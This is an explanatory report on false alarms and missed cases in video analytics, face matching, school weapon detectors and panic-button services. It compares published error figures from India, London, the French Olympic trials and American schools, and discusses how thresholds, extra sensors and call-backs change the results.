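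The rule often favours responding too strongly because it assumes that a response is certain to prevent the harm and that each alert can be considered on its own. If police would arrive in time in only half of cases, a response prevents on average only half of *L*, and the 2% cut-off rises to nearly 4%. A single needless phone call does little harm, but 5,000 a day could keep operators from answering someone who has pressed a panic button.

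Detaining someone requires much stronger evidence. Pollanen cites a survey in which American federal judges put "preponderance of the evidence" at about 55% on average and "clear and convincing" evidence at about 75%. Under the rule, a cut-off above 50% means a wrongful detention does more harm than a missed case. Western Australia Police say that an alert alone is not grounds for arrest.

Nobody can measure *H* and *L* exactly, and the same kind of response may do very different amounts of harm. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras wrongly flagged ten people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that officers didn't stop four of them and spoke to the rest for less than five minutes. But Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified in February 2024, described being stopped as "intimidating" and "aggressive".

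British law doesn't set a threshold either. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, asks forces in its guidance to keep false alerts to "an acceptable level", according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. A British trial of face matching for immigration enforcement had a target false alert rate of 0.1%, according to Biometric Update. That rate would allow 1,000 false alerts a day in the invented city.

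### How many false alarms travellers accept

One way to decide whether false positives are acceptable is to ask the public, as *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) did for the screening of passenger records. Under EU law, authorities compare airline booking data with police databases and with patterns they consider suspicious. At 99.9% accuracy, this screening would still wrongly flag about 500,000 people a year in the EU.

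The researchers surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland in April 2023, randomly assigning 772 to questions about air travel and 778 to the same questions about ferries. Each person read about a group of 200 passengers, some of whom software had flagged. Police then examined the flagged passengers' personal information and found between zero and four real threats and between one and 30 false alarms. The researchers varied both numbers at random.

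Respondents then chose between two priorities: finding criminals, even at the cost of more false alarms, or protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even at the cost of fewer alerts about real threats. The researchers turned each answer into a range. If someone saw ten false alarms and chose security, the number they would accept was taken to lie between 10 and 200. If they chose privacy, it lay between zero and ten. A statistical model combined these ranges into an estimate:

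| | False alarms accepted per 200 passengers | Share of passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel, everyone | 25.8 | 12.9% |
| Air travel, women | 29.4 | 14.7% |
| Air travel, men | 22.9 | 11.4% |
| Ferry travel, everyone | 22.1 | 11.1% |
| Ferry travel, women | 24.9 | 12.5% |
| Ferry travel, men | 19.4 | 9.7% |

A false positive rate of 12.9% would produce 129,000 false alerts a day in the invented city, about 26 times as many as the original detector. Wernick and colleagues calculate that screening at this rate would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU.

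The number of real threats in the story had no detectable effect on the answers. People who read that the police had found nobody dangerous were about as tolerant as people who read that the police had found four criminals. This suggests respondents were expressing a general preference for security over privacy rather than weighing false alarms against real threats.

The story also made a false alarm nearly harmless. Wrongly flagged passengers boarded as normal and never learned that the police had looked at their records. *H* was therefore closer to that of the phone call than to that of a street stop, so the figures don't show that people would accept being questioned or searched this often. The researchers add that Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and that respondents may have assumed the false alarms would happen to someone else.

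The exact estimates are less certain than they look. No participant was shown more than 30 false alarms, so the estimate of 29.4 for women travelling by air is close to the limit of what the experiment tested, and it depends on the model's assumptions about people who would have accepted more. The difference between planes and ferries is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other.

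### Technical remedies and their costs

Raising the threshold is free, but users may resist it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police forces lobbied to keep a face search system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Officers use that system to search custody photographs for leads after a crime, so they had a reason to prefer a long list.

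Video software can also wait until it has detected the same thing in several frames before sending an alert. If a detector is wrong about 1% of frames and its errors are unrelated, it will be wrong three times in a row only once in a million. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that this method, with some other filters, cut false alarms for fire from 52% to 4% with almost no loss of sensitivity.

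But a detector that is wrong about one frame is often wrong about the next. A flickering reflection may look like fire only for an instant, but a crisp packet may look like a gun for as long as the camera can see it. In *TRIM*, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false positive rate only from 83% to 77% when the monitor had to catch 95% of cases. Using more frames also delays alerts, and the system may miss a weapon that is visible for only half a second. Nor does it prevent most unneeded alerts, since a man who triggers one while waiting for his wife will still be there in the next frame.

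A second sensor could be much more effective. Suppose the invented city adds microphones that detect 90% of incidents and wrongly react to 1% of harmless passages, and that their errors are unrelated to the cameras'. If the system sends an alert only when both sensors detect an incident, false alerts fall from 5,000 a day to 50 and precision rises to about 24%, but the system catches 16 incidents instead of 18. If either sensor can raise an alert by itself, false alerts rise to about 15,000 a day. The microphones would also give the police a way to record conversations in the street.

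Some designs get a second signal from the same camera, which is cheaper than adding another sensor. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) combines an object's appearance with the holder's posture, so a gun-shaped object is less likely to raise an alert if the person holding it is relaxed. Poor light or a blocked view can degrade both signals at once, so the gain is smaller than with an independent sensor.

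Software that works in one place may do badly in another. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that earlier systems used foreign data that left out blunt objects found in India. Retraining on local examples can help. *MonitorVLM-v2* (2026) used local feedback in a mine to raise the accuracy of safety violation detection from 69.8% to 77.2% over four rounds. A version without the feedback stayed at 69.9%.

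Citizen Matters reported that, under Bengaluru's tender, the software is expected to become more accurate over time through machine learning. The result from the mine suggests this will happen only if someone records which alerts were wrong and the contractor retrains the software on those records.

Rescaling the scores is not enough on its own. It could help operators in Delhi judge the matches on their screens by making a displayed "70%" correspond to a 70% chance of a true match. But Pollanen proves that a rescaling that keeps cases in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at every threshold, because the software would still rank the same harmless people above the same real threats.

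A police force can also use records of wrong alerts to decide which detectors to switch off. False alerts add up across detectors. If each of Lucknow's 45 scenarios had a false positive rate of 0.01%, together they could flag up to 0.45% of harmless passages. *MonitorVLM-v2* counted correct and incorrect alerts for each safety rule. A police force could do the same and drop any detector whose share of correct alerts falls below *H* / (*H* + *L*), though it would then miss whatever that detector might have caught.

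To get such records before anyone is wrongly stopped, the police can run the software for some weeks without acting on its alerts, then check the recordings. They would still answer emergency calls, but would not respond to a real threat that only the software had noticed. Recordings are enough to identify most wrong detections, but not most unneeded alerts.

Missed cases are even harder to count. In the invented city, a random sample of 10,000 passages would most likely contain no incidents. DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) describes a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station that avoided this problem by having 300 volunteers play the wanted people for a year. According to DW, the software spotted them about 80% of the time and wrongly identified one in 1,000 other people. A spokesperson for the interior ministry told Fortune that the percentage of false positives was "minimal".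 In the invented city, the same software would catch 16 of the 20 real cases and raise 1,000 false alerts a day, a precision of 1.6%.

Trials also need to be large. Biometric Update reported that the British immigration trial scanned about 7,500 faces and had no false alerts. If the actual false positive rate were 0.04%, a trial of that size would still have a 5% chance of producing none. At that rate, a million passages a day would produce 400 false alerts daily.

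## How often have deployed systems been wrong?

The published share of alerts that were false ranges from about 90% in Lucknow's control room to about 0.5% for face matching on London's streets. Some of the gap is real, because it is easier to check whether two pictures show the same person than whether a man is harassing a woman. The rest depends on who counted and whether they treated an unneeded alert as false.

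### Lucknow's control room

Lucknow has 700 cameras running video analytics, and its control room receives 5,000 to 6,000 alerts a day. Each alert appears as a silent notification with a picture or a clip, and an operator decides whether it is genuine. A technician from Allied Digital Services and several of his colleagues told The Wire, in a story the Pulitzer Center carried, that only about 10% of the alerts are genuine.

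This works out at seven to nine alerts per camera a day, of which less than one is valid.

Until September 2025, the control room was open only from 8 am to 8 pm, with 10 to 15 operators on duty at a time. To clear a full day's alerts in those 12 hours, each operator would have had to handle 28 to 50 an hour, or one every 72 to 130 seconds, without a break.

The calculation assumes that operators went through the night's alerts the next morning. If they skipped those alerts, they had less work than calculated. Either way, an alert at night could not bring help. The woman whose abduction in March 2025 triggered no alert had flagged down the autorickshaw at about 1:30 am, so even a correct alert would have gone to a closed control room.

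Operators pass valid alerts to the nearest "Pink Patrol", a police vehicle with a tablet that shows the picture and the nearest landmark. If 10% of alerts are valid, operators pass on 500 to 600 a day. Control room staff said that more than 100 police officers were on mobile patrol, a figure The Wire could not verify. If that figure is about right, each officer would have to attend five or six alerts a day, which is possible but leaves little room for more.

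"Valid" alerts can include smoking and drinking in public, which the software also detects, as well as danger to women. Without a breakdown by alert type, the precision for harassment is unknown. It could be well below 10%, or above 10% if the smoking detector produces most of the false alerts.

The 10% figure is a spoken estimate, not a count from a log. It is fairly credible because the people who gave it look after the system and had no obvious reason to make it sound worse than it is. One of them said the cameras "generate a high number of false positives" and that face recognition was still in testing. When The Wire published, it had not received answers to its questions from the state's police chief or the city's police commissioner.

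Official Indian figures would be better evidence, but the best-known one is too old to judge the software Delhi runs now. In 2019 a Delhi court heard that the police's face matching was less than 1% accurate. Delhi Police's later face-matching figures leave out false alerts.

### What staff at Willesden Green marked as invalid

Transport for London's trial produced a figure that looks like the opposite of Lucknow's: station supervisors marked only about 1% of alerts as invalid.

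The software raised more than 44,000 alerts in the year to September 2023. The system closed 25,000 of them automatically. Most of these were about fare evasion, which TfL and the trade unions had agreed not to send to station staff because confronting a fare dodger can turn violent. The other 19,000 or so went to supervisors, about 55 a day. According to TfL, a supervisor who opened an alert could press one of three buttons:

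- "Valid (Action Required)", if the software was right and somebody needed to respond.
- "Valid (No Action Required)", if the software was right but there was nothing to do.
- "Invalid", if the software had detected something that wasn't there.

The 1% therefore leaves out the many unneeded alerts, which belong under the second button. The software raised just over 7,000 alerts about people entering closed areas, 62% at the gates at the ends of the platforms. Whenever a train terminated at the station, the driver walked through one of these gates and set off a correct but useless alert, until the team took that gate out of the trial. The litter detector was also very accurate, but it found so many newspapers and paper cups that staff complained and TfL disabled it.

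Even as a count of wrong detections, 1% is probably too low. It would mean only 190 wrong detections out of 19,000. The detectors for unfolded bikes and e-scooters raised 644 alerts between them, including some from staged tests, and TfL switched both off because of the "high numbers of false alerts". The e-scooter detector, for example, could not distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter. If a third of the 644 alerts were wrong, they alone would exceed 190.

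The likely explanation is that many supervisors didn't press "Invalid" when an alert was wrong. Using the dashboard was voluntary. Staff acknowledged just over 60% of the live alerts, and the rest never got a verdict. They acknowledged only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, such as those for someone standing over the yellow line. Some supervisors responded hours or days late, and the team eventually set the system to close any alert after an hour.

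These measures can differ widely. In an invented example, a station gets 100 alerts. Ten need a response, 60 correctly show drivers walking through a gate but need no response, and 30 are for children's scooters misidentified as e-scooters. Wrong detections make up 30% of the alerts, while 90% need no response. If supervisors mark one scooter alert invalid and ignore the other 29, the share marked invalid is 1%.

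The 90% figure for Lucknow is the paid operators' own estimate of the share of alerts they rejected. The closest equivalent for Willesden Green would be the share of live alerts that supervisors did not mark as valid, which cannot be calculated because of the missing third.

### The French trials, by type of detection

In May 2023 France passed a law allowing police and transport operators to run video analytics at large events, with the Paris Olympics in mind. The law required an independent evaluation. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) is the most detailed official record of how such software performs in use, because it reports results separately for each type of detection.

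It also separates "technical" false positives, which are wrong detections, from "operational" ones, which are unneeded alerts, such as a report of a maintenance worker on the tracks.

The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP all used software from Wintics. The table shows their counts for the 2024 Games and the percentages calculated from those counts.

| Detection | Operator and event | Alerts | Wrong detections | Relevant to staff |
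|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) | 11 (0.7%) |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) | not given |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) | 2 (1%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 (62%) | 21 (8%) |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | not given |
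| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) | not given |
| Sudden crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | not given |

About 75% of RATP's 2,085 alerts were correct, but only 14 (0.7%) were relevant to the people who received them, so the accuracy figure alone would make the system seem more useful than it was.

The Paris police had better results. Of their 431 alerts, 55 (13%) led the command room to take some action. The police kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

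Abandoned objects were difficult to detect because the software has to decide whether a bag has an owner. It missed owners who were sitting down, standing outside the camera's view or wearing clothes the colour of the floor. At SNCF's stations, 94 of the 168 wrong detections were station furniture and 35 were reflections, puddles or patches of light. The software also mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for objects. Of the 102 objects it identified correctly, 81 were cleaning equipment.

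SNCF also reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but by its own counts the share was at most 78%. It had 102 correct alerts for objects and five for crowd density at the Games. It also had 660 correct alerts for forbidden areas across six events, and even if all of those came from the Olympics, the total would be 767.

The detectors for fire and for people who had fallen were the weakest. The fire detectors reacted to headlights, flashing police lights, illuminated signs and low sun on fountains. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls during the set-up phase because the software confused people on the ground with objects of similar size. In Cannes, the software once mistook the pavement for a person.

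Cannes used different software, from Videtics, and had the heaviest load of alerts. During the film festival the system raised 37,194 alerts. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene, and left the remaining 31% unexamined. One police officer at a time watched the system. The festival lasts just under two weeks, so the officer on duty would have received an alert about every half minute, day and night.

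The city was also the only place to test gun detection. Wintics did not offer it because the company did not consider its software good enough. At the festival, the detector raised alerts for outstretched arms and for a person scratching their nose, and missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying. For later events, the city used lower cameras and raised the threshold for alerts. At the Christmas market, the software detected the weapons of soldiers on patrol and a toy gun won at a fairground stall, but it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for guns.

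The soldiers' rifles are a good test of the detector, but an alert about them is unnecessary, as is an alert about a train driver at a gate.

Few operators tried to measure missed cases. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on samples of footage and wanted staff to stage incidents such as abandoning a bag. Only some operators sampled footage, and only occasionally. SNCF later reviewed its incident logs and found no incidents that its detectors should have caught on the cameras and at the times in question.

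Some of the low error counts also come from settings that prevented nearly all alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for detecting sudden crowd movements so high that the system recorded none during the Olympics. At that setting, it might also have missed a real stampede.

Over the whole trial, the committee found very few incidents that needed a response and that staff would have missed without the software. It counted one for the Paris police and seven for SNCF. RATP passed 62 cases to its security control room for a further check, and a few led to an intervention.

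These numbers may understate the system's usefulness. There were so many police in streets and stations during the Games that officers often saw a problem before the software could help. The committee also argued that an alert can be useful without leading to an intervention, if it makes an operator check a possible danger and rule it out. It concluded that the system had some practical value, though limited. The French Senate considered the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping or abandoning the system, and a bill for the 2030 Winter Games brought the experiment back.

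### Weapon detectors in American schools

Baltimore County in Maryland bought gun-detection software called Omnilert for its public schools in 2023. It scans images from 9,500 school cameras and alerts principals, safety assistants and the district's security staff when it detects a possible gun. Staff then cancel the alert or validate it, which means calling the police.

By late 2025 the software had sent thousands of alerts. Fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to a report by the state's Inspector General for Education that The Banner, a local news outlet, described. The rest were needless, but the published figure doesn't separate objects mistaken for guns, such as a crisp packet, from real guns on police officers' belts. The alerts that did require a call were not necessarily all for guns, since staff call the police when a picture looks dangerous and find out later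 whether it was.

The detector may nonetheless have a very low false positive rate. Even if "thousands" means nearly 10,000, the cameras raised only about one alert each in two years. A camera in Lucknow raises several times as many in a day. Precision is below 1% mainly because guns in schools are rare. Cancelling an alert takes a member of staff a minute, but in October 2025 an alert that staff had already cancelled still led armed police to a pupil at Kenwood High School.

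Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried CurvePoint's Wi-AI, a weapons detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb the signals, and the system checks for patterns associated with hidden weapons. It had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the school switched it off in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

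The school had hoped for 95% accuracy. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the district's superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a local television station. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, objected that Hempfield was a test site rather than a working deployment, and blamed conditions there for the unreliable results. That defence is reasonable, and the pilot served its purpose. The company is refunding the district's money, and the school kept its older walk-through detector in use.

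No alert counts are available, so the actual error rate is unknown. But 95% would have been a poor target if it meant that 5% of pupils without a weapon set off an alert, because a school with 2,000 pupils would have had 100 false alerts every morning.

### Face matching in London, per face and per alert

London's Metropolitan Police publish figures for every face-matching deployment, which makes theirs the best record of any system here. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment's watchlist size, threshold and alerts, and what officers did about the alerts. The figures for the 248 deployments from 6 January to 7 September 2026 add up to about 4.07 million faces, 2,435 alerts and 13 confirmed false alerts.

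False alerts were 0.5% of alerts and 0.0003% of faces, or one for every 313,000 faces. The "False Alert Rate" column gives false alerts as a share of faces, so its entry for Croydon on 9 January is 0.01%, although one alert in nine (11%) was false.

The rates have barely changed in two years. Police carried out 203 deployments in the year to September 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). Ten of the 2,077 alerts were wrong, according to POST, the UK parliament's science and technology office. That is again 0.5% of alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, the BBC reported.

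South East Londoner, a local news site, found from the deployment records that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure is seven in eight, so it could come from as few as eight alerts, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

In these records, "false" means that the software matched a passer-by with the wrong person. Officers usually find out by stopping the person and checking who they are. When they can't, they have to guess. The 2026 record has 38 alerts under "true alerts unconfirmed" and none under "false alerts unconfirmed", so the police counted every unconfirmed alert as true. If all 38 were wrong, the share of false alerts would rise to only 2.1%.

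A correct match doesn't always give the police anything to do. Of the 200 alerts in January 2026, officers made an arrest after 112, recorded some other outcome for 23 and took no action on 65, about a third. Only two of the 200 alerts were false, so at least 63 of those 65 were correct.

Even a correct match can lead police to stop someone who is doing nothing wrong, and some watchlist entries make this likely. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The other 27 had apparently done nothing wrong that day, and for them the experience was much the same as a false alert. The police may still consider such checks worthwhile, since offenders who expect them have a reason to keep to their conditions.

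London's low error rate has several causes. The threshold is 0.64 at every deployment, the watchlist has only 15,000 to 19,000 faces, and the vans go to busy places where the police expect to find wanted people. Matching faces to a watchlist is also a better-defined task than recognising a threat. The figures don't include missed cases, so nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

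The trial at London's railway stations had an even lower error rate per face but achieved far less. By late September 2026, British Transport Police had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. The trial had produced one false match and no arrests directly from face matching, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At the street deployments' alert rate, that many faces would have produced about 300 alerts. The force had already extended the trial in August, to Underground stations and until November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

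### The records side by side

Ranking the results below from best to worst would be misleading because the last column reports a different measure in almost every row. The London street figures and the French wrong detections come closest to being comparable, since both count the software's mistakes.

| System and source | Period | Alerts | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucknow video analytics (Pulitzer Center) | 2025 | 5,000–6,000 a day | About 90% false | Alerts that operators reject, by staff estimate |
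| Willesden Green station (TfL) | Oct 2022–Sept 2023 | About 19,000 live | About 1% invalid | Wrong detections that supervisors chose to mark |
| RATP, three detectors (Comité d'évaluation) | 2024 Olympics | 2,085 | 25% wrong; 99.3% not relevant | Wrong detections; then all alerts of no use to staff |
| SNCF, forbidden areas and objects (Comité d'évaluation) | Six events, 56 days | 1,522 | 43% wrong | Wrong detections |
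| Paris police, four detectors (Comité d'évaluation) | 2024 Paralympics | 431 | 10% wrong; 87% led to no action | Wrong detections; then all alerts without a response |
| Cannes film festival (Comité d'évaluation) | 2024 | 37,194, of which operators handled 25,639 | None of those handled needed an officer | Alerts that sent nobody to the scene |
| Baltimore County schools (The Banner) | 2023–2025 | "Thousands" | Over 99% did not need police | Wrong detections and unneeded alerts together |
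| Hempfield school (TechSpot) | Pilot, ended 2026 | Not published | "Not near 95%" accurate | Undefined |
| London streets, face matching (Metropolitan Police) | 6 Jan–7 Sept 2026 | 2,435 from 4.07 million faces | 0.5% of alerts; 0.0003% of faces | Matches with the wrong person |
| London stations, face matching (Liang) | To Sept 2026 | Total not given; over 500,000 faces | One false match, no direct arrests | Matches with the wrong person |

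## How do panic buttons and safety apps fail?

Most panic button presses are accidents, tests or pranks, even though the alerts should be far more reliable than those from cameras because a person, rather than software, decides that there is danger. Some real alerts reach nobody who can help.

### From the press to the patrol car

A typical alert has five stages:

1. Trigger. Someone presses a button, taps an app or says a set phrase.
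2. Location. The phone or vehicle tracker works out where it is, usually from satellite signals.
3. Message. The device sends the location and the user's details by mobile data or SMS, or opens a voice call.
4. Call-back. An operator phones to ask what is wrong.
5. Dispatch. The operator sends the nearest patrol.

The main national service is 112, which people can reach by calling, through an app or with a phone's panic button. The government required that button in new handsets from early 2017, according to a 2019 home ministry reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. On smartphones, three quick presses of the power button place the call.

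Delhi Police launched their own app, Himmat ("courage"), in 2015. Its alerts went to the control room, which passed them to nearby patrol cars and the head of the local police station, as Oneindia's *Rajnath Singh launches women safety mobile app 'Himmat'* reported.

Panic buttons in taxis and buses send alerts through the vehicle's location tracker, often to a transport office instead of the police. At Bengaluru's Safety Islands, the operator doesn't need to call back because they can already see and talk to the caller.

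### Pocket calls, tests and pranks

The number of false alerts from panic buttons depends mainly on how many devices there are and how often each one goes off by mistake. If a city has 10 million phones and each calls 112 by accident once every 50 days, the control room gets 200,000 accidental calls a day.

In 2022, Bengaluru's 112 emergency service received 79.5 million calls, or 218,000 a day, The Hindu reported. A recorded menu answered first, and 77.6 million calls ended there. Of the 1.87 million that reached an operator, 883,000 were silent, 727,000 were enquiries and 259,000 were requests for police help. Those requests made up 0.3% of all calls, but 14% of those an operator answered. The police blamed the phone shortcut that dials 112 after three presses of a button, because it is easily set off by children or in a trouser pocket.

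Deccan Herald has published two call totals for 2024. One report gave 2.69 million, about 58% of them silent or prank calls, while *Bengaluru's 'Namma 112' handles 5.2 lakh calls in 2025* gives 423,912. The larger figure probably covers calls that reached an operator, and the smaller one only requests for help. If so, requests for help doubled from 259,000 in 2022 to 522,742 in 2025, but it is unclear whether accidental calls fell.

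Some false calls are deliberate. Most of Bengaluru's operators are women, and officers said that some men call 112 to make sexual remarks to them. Operators received 30 calls from one number in a day.

The City of Calgary, in Canada, says its 911 service receives over 300 accidental calls a day, most of them from mobile phones. The city warns about the iPhone's Emergency SOS feature, which dials 911 after five quick presses of the power button, but doesn't say how many of the accidental calls come from the feature.

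Very few alarms from panic buttons in Bengaluru's vehicles have been genuine. In 2025 the transport department's control centre received 500 to 700 alarms a day, mostly from pupils on school buses, curious cab passengers and drivers testing the device. The centre's project manager, Vijay Mithun Kumar, told Deccan Herald that only 17 had ever been genuine. Two months at that rate would bring at least 30,000 alarms, so the genuine share is probably below 0.1%. Most of the 17 were road-rage incidents, and only two or three needed the police. The News Minute's *Costly but useless* gives an average of 18 genuine alarms a day, citing Deccan Herald among others, but this looks like a misreading of the total.

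Most people who sent alerts through the Himmat safety app were testing it. By 25 February 2015, users had sent 1,510 alerts, 1,139 of them from Delhi, and all but two were tests, according to a reply to the Parliament of India. SheThePeople, citing the Times of India, reported a later count of 45 genuine alerts out of 3,416. Novelty explains some of this, but real use didn't grow as testing declined. The police logged 123 actionable complaints through the app in 2015 and 36 in 2016.

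Say Help, a private app that police in Delhi's Central district adopted in September 2025, can also be activated by voice. Saying "Help, help, help" or a phrase the user has chosen starts a live video feed to the control room. Rizwan (2025), in *Inside The App That Sends Police Live Video The Moment Someone Says*, reported about 40 alerts a day. Of these, often more than ten were accidental, many others were tests, and staff forwarded one or two to the police.

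| Service and source | Period | Activations | Genuine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 in Bengaluru (The Hindu) | 2022 | 79.5 million | 259,000 requests for police | 0.3% |
| Vehicle buttons, Bengaluru centre (Deccan Herald) | To 2025 | 500–700 a day | 17 in total | Probably below 0.1% |
| Himmat (Parliament of India) | To 25 Feb 2015 | 1,510 | 2 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Himmat (SheThePeople) | After launch | 3,416 | 45 | 1.3% |
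| Say Help (Rizwan) | Late 2025 | About 40 a day | 1–2 a day forwarded | 2.5–5% |

Automatic triggers have the same base-rate problem as cameras because they check every movement or sound. Bengaluru's vehicle devices also raise an alarm when a vehicle tilts dangerously, and some phones and watches call for help after what their sensors register as a crash or a hard fall. A scream detector would have to distinguish screams of fear from those of children playing. Say Help asks the user to repeat a new phrase three times and accepts it if the software recognises it twice. This tests whether the app can recognise the phrase, but not how often a television will set it off.

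Unlike a false face match, a false press of a panic button rarely casts suspicion on a stranger. It usually wastes the operator's time and may delay help for the next caller. There are exceptions. Someone could use Say Help during a quarrel to send the police after the other person. Sharma (2026) reports in *When a tiny matchstick brought Jaipur's new smart bus to a halt* that in June 2026 a matchstick jammed in a bus's panic button set off the siren and locked about 30 passengers inside for nearly ten minutes. Locking the doors was part of the bus's safety design, but in a real attack it could have trapped the victim with the attacker.

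To deter false alerts, Himmat's rules cancelled a user's registration after three, even if she had sent them by accident. This could have cut off women with faulty phones, and it discouraged users from sending a test alert, the only way to check that the button worked.

### Buttons that reach nobody

Many panic buttons don't work. A reporter for the Indian Express took 50 Uber rides in Delhi in 2022 and found active buttons in only seven cabs, according to Open Magazine's *Touch and Go*. In Bengaluru, a cab driver pressed the panic button in front of The News Minute's reporters and nothing happened, although the cab's owner had paid Rs 16,000 for the equipment.

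A panic button may work but send its alert to the wrong office. In August 2023 Delhi's Anti-Corruption Branch found that no alert from the panic buttons in the city's buses, taxis and autorickshaws had reached the police's 112 control room, because nobody had linked the two systems (Telangana Today's *Panic buttons in Delhi buses, taxis fail to serve purpose* (2023)). Two months earlier the Delhi government had told NDTV that the buttons worked and immediately set off alarms at two transport control centres. Both statements can be true, since a passenger's alert could reach a transport clerk, who would then have to contact the police.

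Official inspections have not resolved doubts about whether panic buttons are installed and working. Hindustan Times' *CCTV, panic buttons, ban on curtains* (2026) reported that in September 2026, after a gang rape on a bus in Greater Noida, near Delhi, the city's transport department again told operators that every bus must have a working tracker and panic button. Maharashtra ordered checks in December 2025 after complaints about buttons that did not work (India TV's *Panic Button*). In October 2026, Joshi's *Plea in Bombay High Court alleges RTOs registering public vehicles without GPS* described a petition alleging that the state's transport offices still certified vehicles without the equipment.

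Location errors can send an alert to the wrong police station. Mahesh Salgaonkar, who developed Say Help, wanted software to route alerts automatically. But Delhi's police boundaries are mapped as bands 100 metres thick, and the software couldn't determine which station was responsible for an alert from inside a band. Staff now choose the station by hand.

Safety Islands help people who have no phone, or have just lost one. Deccan Herald's *Bengaluru's blue lifeline* (2025) reports that police responded to 188 distress calls from the 50 islands between 30 June 2024 and November 2025, 62 of them about phone thefts. That is about one call per island every four and a half months, though the newspaper calls it "rapid adoption". The police haven't published the number of false presses, so the precision is unknown. Usage was lower in Karnal, a city north of Delhi. The Tribune's *No distress call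 made from emergency boxes in Karnal in 3 years* reported that the roadside boxes there had received only test calls in that time.

Other people in danger never press the button. A Bengaluru bus driver, Shrinivasa, told The News Minute that a woman who felt unsafe would ring the women's helpline instead. Women with the Himmat app reportedly found it easier to call relatives. A button that only summons the police is of little use to someone who fears them or expects them not to believe her. The control room's records include none of these missed cases.

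### Checking with a phone call

Calling back is the easiest way to find out whether an alert is real. It takes a minute or two and avoids sending a patrol car to a false alarm. Deciding what to do when nobody answers is harder, because the call handler can't tell whether a phone in a pocket set off the alert by accident or a woman needs help and cannot speak.

Himmat's operators called the user and, if she didn't pick up, sent the nearest patrol van and contacted the relatives she had listed. This is the safest rule for someone who can't talk, but it only works when there are few alerts. In 2022, Bengaluru's 112 operators received about 2,400 silent calls a day, compared with about 710 requests for police help. Sending a car to every silent call would have more than quadrupled dispatches.

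The recorded menu filters out far more calls than any operator could, but it takes 21 seconds. A man named Arun Kumar N.T. asked the Karnataka High Court to order its removal. Nobody knows how many of the 77.6 million callers who dropped out in 2022 needed help. If just one in a thousand did, that would be 77,600 people, equal to 30% of the number who got through and asked for the police.

A worse flaw in the vehicle system is that it can warn a dangerous driver that his passenger has asked for help. When an alarm sounds, staff at the Bengaluru centre phone the vehicle's owner, who then connects them to the driver. If the driver is the threat, he can say that the passenger pressed the button by mistake. In the Lucknow murder of March 2025, the driver was one of the two accused.

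Many alarms may not get even that check. Shrinivasa said the centre called back in perhaps one case in 100, because passengers kept pressing the buttons at random. Two conductors also said calls didn't always come. The centre has 30 staff in three shifts. Each person would handle only about 17 to 23 alarms per shift, which should leave time to phone. If the drivers are right, staff have probably stopped believing the alarms. Or the buses' buttons may not have been fully connected, since Deccan Herald reported that the city bus company was still waiting for tenders to fit the new devices.

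Bengaluru's police have asked for phones to show a confirmation prompt before calling 112, and B. Dayananda, then the police commissioner, said some telecom operators had added one. If the phone calls only after the user confirms, a woman whose attacker grabs her phone before she can confirm won't get through. A countdown that places the call unless she cancels it would still call for help, but it would also let through more pocket calls.

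Say Help avoids the call-back by letting staff watch the video. They judge the user's expression, tone and surroundings. Nikhil Bharadwaj, a constable who oversees the project, said that with experience "you start recognising what looks staged". Staff could still mistake a woman hiding her fear for someone testing the app. When unsure, they forward the alert, which is sensible with 40 alerts a day but would be much harder with 4,000.

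### Delhi's eight-minute response

Delhi's average 112 response time fell from 11 minutes 53 seconds to 8 minutes 2 seconds. In November 2026 a senior police officer quoted by Singh credited the fall to directives Amit Shah had issued on 24 October, less than four weeks earlier. The published figures are undated, so they don't show whether the fall came before or after the directives.

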